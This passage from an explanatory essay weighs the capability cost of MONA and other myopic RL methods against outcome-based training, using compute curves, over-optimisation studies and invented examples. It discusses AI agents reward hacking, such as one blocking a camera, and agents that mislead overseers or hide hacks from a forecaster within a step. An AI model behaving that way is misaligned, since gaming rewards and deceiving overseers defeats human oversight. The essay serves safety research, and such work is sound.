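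*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) gives some reason to hope for better foresight. It trained reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH set and used them to score solutions to harder problems, at levels 4 and 5. A reward model can evidently recognise good solutions to problems harder than those it was trained on. Maths is a favourable case, though, because a bad step often contains an error that a judge can find. With AlphaGo's move 37, by contrast, experts couldn't tell why the move was good.

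The best experimental evidence for a lower ceiling comes from the camera task. Farquhar and colleagues mostly solved it with value iteration, which calculates the best policy for a given horizon instead of learning it from samples, so slow learning can't explain a shortfall there. With noisy approval and a horizon of one step, the agent performed the intended behaviour less reliably. Letting it count rewards from a moderate number of steps ahead restored good performance without hacking, but a long horizon brought the hack back. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

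The more boxes it took to block the camera, the further ahead the agent could look without learning to block it. A developer wouldn't normally know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon and give up some performance. A longer horizon also may not help. The paper constructs a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

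An overseer can also foresee more with help. It could commission research, let the agent argue for its action before rating it, or predict how useful an action will be without being able to finish the task itself. Each of these would help the overseer approve good strategies it would otherwise miss. But an agent that argues for its action has more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step, and a powerful forecaster might correctly predict a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack. How well the agent can perform and how safe the approach is therefore both depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues leave it to others to measure this trade-off in a realistic setting.

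### The price of judgement

Approval takes computation or human time that outcome-based RL with an automatic checker doesn't need. In the same discussion, a reader imagined a computer-using agent whose actions are each about ten tokens long, with other models debating every action for 10,000 tokens. The review would produce a thousand times as much text as the agent. Someone replied that they considered the debate unnecessary for agents of modest ability, and recommended larger steps of perhaps 100 actions. Reviewing each of those steps with the same 10,000 tokens would produce only ten times as much text as the agent.

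Larger steps take less work to supervise, but they give the agent more room both to plan well and to hack within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. In January 2025 they thought current systems probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first. They wanted the trade-offs explored before developers have to rely on the method.

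## Estimate the capability cost of a safer training method

No published study appears to have fitted a compute curve to MONA or any other myopic method. Heath's runs were too short to show a ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues leave dense rewards and more expensive checkers to future work. A developer who wants to know how much capability a myopic method loses therefore has to measure it. The log-sigmoid law suits this measurement because it separates slower learning from a lower ceiling.

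### A cost needs a target

In an invented example, a developer trains the same model in two ways, and both curves start at a pass rate of 0.30. The standard method, outcome-based RL, has a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. The safer alternative has a ceiling of 0.59, an exponent of 1.6 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. Solving the log-sigmoid law for compute gives the GPU-hours needed to reach a score $R$:

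$$C(R) = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

For a target of 0.50, this gives

$$2542\left(\frac{0.20}{0.11}\right)^{1/1.92} \approx 3{,}470, \qquad 4000\left(\frac{0.20}{0.09}\right)^{1/1.6} \approx 6{,}590$$

The second number divided by the first is the compute multiplier at that target.

| Target pass rate | Standard (GPU-hours) | Alternative (GPU-hours) | Compute multiplier |
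|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,730 | 2,680 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 3,470 | 6,590 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 5,350 | 12,570 | 2.4 |
| 0.58 | 8,140 | 32,100 | 3.9 |
| 0.60 | 14,900 | Never | No finite value |

The same pair of curves gives a multiplier of 1.9 or 3.9 depending on the target score, and the alternative can never reach 0.60 because its ceiling is lower. A claim that a safer method "doubles the cost of training" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the target score.

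The alternative is 7.3 points behind at 4,000 GPU-hours, 4.0 at 16,000 and 2.1 at 100,000. This gap shrinks while the compute multiplier grows, because each additional point takes a lot of compute close to a ceiling. Quoting only the gap at 100,000 GPU-hours could make the method look good, and quoting only the multiplier at 0.58 could make it look bad, so it's best to publish both, along with the fitted curves.

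### Make the comparison fair

Both methods should start from the same saved model and train on the same problems. Any supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example solutions before reinforcement learning, should also be the same. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that longer fine-tuning raises the initial chance of success, which lets reinforcement learning improve the model quickly. With a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths, the fine-tuned versions improved faster, while the version without fine-tuning stayed near zero at first. If only one method's runs had the extra fine-tuning, its effect could easily be mistaken for an advantage of that method.

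The developer also has to choose which standard method to compare against. Giving both methods the same feedback, as Farquhar and colleagues did, isolates the effect of myopia. But a developer who would otherwise use an automatic answer checker, with no overseer, needs to know how much capability they would lose by making the whole switch, so their standard runs should use plain outcome-based RL. Running both versions of the standard method would show how much of the loss comes from ignoring later rewards and how much comes from the overseer.

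The overseer's compute belongs in $C$. If the overseer uses a constant share of the compute, counting it multiplies every compute value on the curve, including the midpoint, by the same factor and leaves the ceiling and exponent unchanged. If the overseer accounted for a third of the alternative's GPU-hours in the example, leaving it out would lower the midpoint from 4,000 to 2,667 and the multiplier at 0.50 from 1.9 to 1.3, which would hide most of the extra compute the alternative needs.

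The compute used to train the overseer doesn't grow with the run, and adding it to every point would distort the early part of the curve, so it is better to report it separately. Human ratings also need their own line, in hours or money.

Equal tuning is harder to achieve, because outcome-based RL has had years of work and a new method hasn't. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings under which both methods worked and didn't tune them further. That was enough to show that MONA removes a hack, but not to estimate how much capability it loses. Khatri and colleagues found that a small change in one clipping threshold moved the ceiling by more than the 0.02 gap between the two methods in this example. The best settings also change with the compute budget, as Cheng and colleagues found for the number of answers per problem, so each method needs tuning at each budget.

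Tuning the standard method more than the safer one can make the safer one look less capable when it isn't. Suppose the developer tries eight settings for the standard method and two for the safer one, all equally good, and the fitted ceilings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of the eight will be about 0.014 above the mean and the best of the two about 0.006 above, so the standard method will seem better by almost 0.01 through luck alone. To avoid this, the developer can try the same number of settings for each method, retrain the best setting for each with new random seeds, and compare only the new runs.

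### Score what neither method optimises

The reward used in training is the wrong score for this comparison. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will "almost by definition" earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because only ordinary training optimises the total reward. The reward is also a proxy for the true objective, and training can raise it while the true objective stops improving or falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

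Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could check the true objective (as the gold model defined it) throughout. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold score first rose with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point and then declined. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, get worse in a similar way when they move too far from their starting point.

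Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe distance depends on the data behind the proxy. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain in true quality, $\Delta$, then obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all the answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, moving further can help. Once $K$ passes the other term, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Each tenfold increase in data adds only about 2.3 to the safe $K$.

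To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The law explained 97–99% of the variation. But they optimised by picking the answer the proxy scored highest among many samples, or by reweighting the model's answers directly, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

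Training runs provide more direct evidence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using another language model to choose the better of two stories at each step. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results on an Elo scale. In one run, the writer and judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The writer's gold rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer the peak version's story to the later version's about 85% of the time.

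The ranking of the methods also changed during training. The writer trained with a judge that had no special training peaked lower, but by step 460 it was ahead, at 542. A short comparison would therefore have favoured the specially trained judge. This result is weaker evidence about the stories' actual quality, because the gold model is itself a learned judge and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

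Over-optimisation can also begin early. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 steps. Updating the proxy made it agree with the expert again, but the next round of training over-optimised it just as quickly. A proxy also trained on the expert's written feedback was more robust. A developer who evaluated once every 100 updates, as Khatri and colleagues did, would have only two measurements before a failure this fast.

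Suppose the standard curve in the invented example shows only the proxy score, while the alternative's proxy and true scores agree.

| GPU-hours | Standard, proxy score | Standard, true score | Alternative, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 50% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 53% | 51.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 49% | 56.2% |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the alternative is four points behind on the proxy score but seven points ahead on the true score. A developer who looked only at the proxy would reject the better method, believing that it sacrificed too much capability for safety.

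The log-sigmoid law can't describe a true score that rises and then falls, so the developer should report the measured scores rather than fit a ceiling to them. A supporter of outcome-based RL could reasonably reply that training should stop at the peak. If the developer can measure the true score often enough to find the peak, the alternative should be compared with the peak score of 53%, which it passes after about 9,300 GPU-hours.

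Cheng and colleagues fit their curves only to "record-breaking" checkpoints, those that score higher than every earlier one. This is sensible for finding the best settings at each budget, but estimating how much capability a safer method loses requires every checkpoint. Keeping only the record-breaking ones would leave out the fall from 53% to 49% here.

MONA needs the same scrutiny, because the overseer's approval is also a proxy and the method doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Plotting approval against the true score would show whether these hacks are happening.

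Depending on the task, the true score might come from hidden tests or from experts who examine the finished work at length. Expert judgements are expensive, so there will be fewer of them and the score will be less precise. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent answers, compared with 0.4 with 16,000. Reserving some problems for the final comparison is also worthwhile, because the developer will tune the methods on the rest and could end up optimising the true score by hand.

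### How many runs are enough

The ceilings in the invented example differ by 0.02, which equals the error margin that Khatri and colleagues suggest for a single fitted ceiling. If the alternative's ceiling were 0.61 and nothing else changed, the multiplier at 0.50 would be 1.7 instead of 1.9, and the method could reach 0.60 with 2.2 times the standard compute. If the ceiling were 0.57, the multiplier at 0.50 would be 2.2, and the method could not reach even 0.58. The extra compute needed is therefore much easier to estimate for a modest target than for one near the ceiling, and "never" is the least certain entry in the table.

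Repeated runs help with the random part of this error. If the fitted ceilings have a standard deviation of $s$ and each method has $n$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Requiring a gap $\delta$ to equal two standard errors gives

$$n = \frac{8s^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $s = 0.01$, distinguishing a ceiling gap of 0.01 from zero takes about eight runs per method, and a gap of 0.02 takes two. Two runs are too few to estimate $s$ well, so its value would have to come from earlier experiments. It could also be larger. The three repeated ScaleRL runs are consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.018, which would raise the requirement to 26 runs per method for a gap of 0.01 and seven for a gap of 0.02.

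Even with eight runs per method, a developer will miss a true gap of exactly 0.01 about half the time, because the measured gap will fall below 0.01. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% takes about 16 runs per method.

The standard method makes 90% of its gain by about 8,000 GPU-hours and the alternative by about 16,000, so running each method eight times to those points would take about 192,000 GPU-hours. That is about half of what Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study.

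Most developers need to know whether the gap could be large enough to matter, rather than to prove that a gap of one point exists. Suppose four runs per method give a measured gap of 0.005, again with $s = 0.01$. Two standard errors are 0.014, so the plausible range runs from the safer method being 0.9 points better to it being 1.9 points worse. The safer method may still reduce capability, but a developer who could accept a loss of two points has enough evidence to go ahead, as long as the fits are sound.

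### Lengthen the task

A one-step task has no later rewards to ignore, so myopia does not reduce capability there. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps, which gives a loss of capability very little chance to appear. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on tasks of increasing length, keeping the kind of step and the overseer the same.

The earlier calculation for an imperfect overseer, in which each step multiplies the average chance of success by 0.995, shows how much this might matter. The results below assume that the standard method has a ceiling of 0.61 at every length and that run-to-run variation is still 0.01.

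| Steps in the task | Alternative's ceiling | Gap | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.006 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.586 | 0.024 | 2 |
| 32 | 0.520 | 0.090 | 1 |

A large study of two-step tasks could find no loss of capability where a small study of 32-step tasks would find a serious one. Longer tasks use more compute per run and their results probably vary more, so the actual reduction in runs would be smaller than the table suggests. Still, a developer with a limited budget would learn more from a few long tasks than from many repeats of a short one.

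In this model, the logarithm of the ratio between the two ceilings falls linearly with task length. Plotting it for lengths of 4, 8, 16 and 32, for example, would give a rough forecast for 64. If agents had more chances to undo their mistakes on longer tasks, the line would flatten and the forecast would be too pessimistic. The alternative could even learn faster on long tasks and still have a lower ceiling.

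If a ceiling gap does appear, a less strict version of MONA can help to explain it. Farquhar and colleagues describe *M-step myopia*, which counts the immediate rewards for the current step and the next $M$ steps, then uses the overseer's approval for everything after that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{j-i}\,r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

Here $a_j$ is the action at step $j$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. If the gap closes at $M = 3$, the overseer is probably missing benefits that show up within a few steps. If the gap closes only when $M$ covers most of the task, the useful strategies depend on long chains of consequences and will be hard to recover without also allowing long hacks. This test has to use the true score, because a hack would raise the proxy too.

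### What the penalty means for adoption

A developer can choose to make up for a speed penalty by training for longer. In the invented example, reaching 0.58 on 80 chips takes about four days with the standard method and 17 days with the alternative. Whether that is acceptable depends on the budget and the deadline. Faster hardware or a more efficient overseer would shorten the training time.

More training can't remove a ceiling penalty, but other changes might offset it. A larger pretrained model, for example, could raise the ceiling by more than the two-point penalty. That would be enough for a developer whose product has to reach a fixed standard. It would help less in a race with a competitor, who could combine the same larger model with outcome-based RL.

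Using a better overseer addresses the cause more directly. If the overseer is a learned model, collecting more of the same data may be a slow way to improve it. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about 24% when $p = 1$. A larger overseer looks more promising, because Raychev and colleagues found that increasing the judge's size improved the writer even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This would raise the compute per update, so the developer would accept a speed penalty to reduce the ceiling penalty.

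A developer can't reliably choose the overseer by its accuracy on a fixed test, though. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories, but training with judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The developer has to test candidate overseers in training runs.

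Whether either kind of penalty is acceptable depends on the application. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that MONA may be worth the lost capability early on, when a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust a monitor to catch them. A two-point loss could be worth accepting in that case, but MONA would add very little protection for a maths tutor with a reliable answer checker.

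Making this decision from short runs is risky because the capability penalty can change in either direction with more training. The penalty shrinks if the safer method is mainly slower, as in the invented example. It persists if the two methods' ceilings are about as far apart as their early scores. It can become an advantage for the safer method if the standard method starts to over-optimise its proxy.

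A small early penalty can also grow. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* shows how this could happen when the reward is lenient. Suppose a task has ten decisions and the lenient rule rewards any attempt with at least eight correct. In this simplified model, accuracy initially rises 36 times as fast as under a strict rule that requires all ten. But late in training, the lenient rule keeps rewarding attempts that contain mistakes. According to the model's long-run formulas, a learner that has trained for 1,000 units of time needs a total of about 5,000 units to halve its error under the strict rule and about a trillion under the lenient one.

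An overseer that approves steps with small errors could have a similar effect, putting the alternative ahead early in training but far behind later. The outcome-based method might also go a long time without visible progress, then late in training discover a strategy that the overseer would never have approved. Before committing to the full run, the developer should extend at least one run of each method well past its midpoint and check the true score. If approval is still rising but the true score has stopped rising, more compute is unlikely to close the gap.
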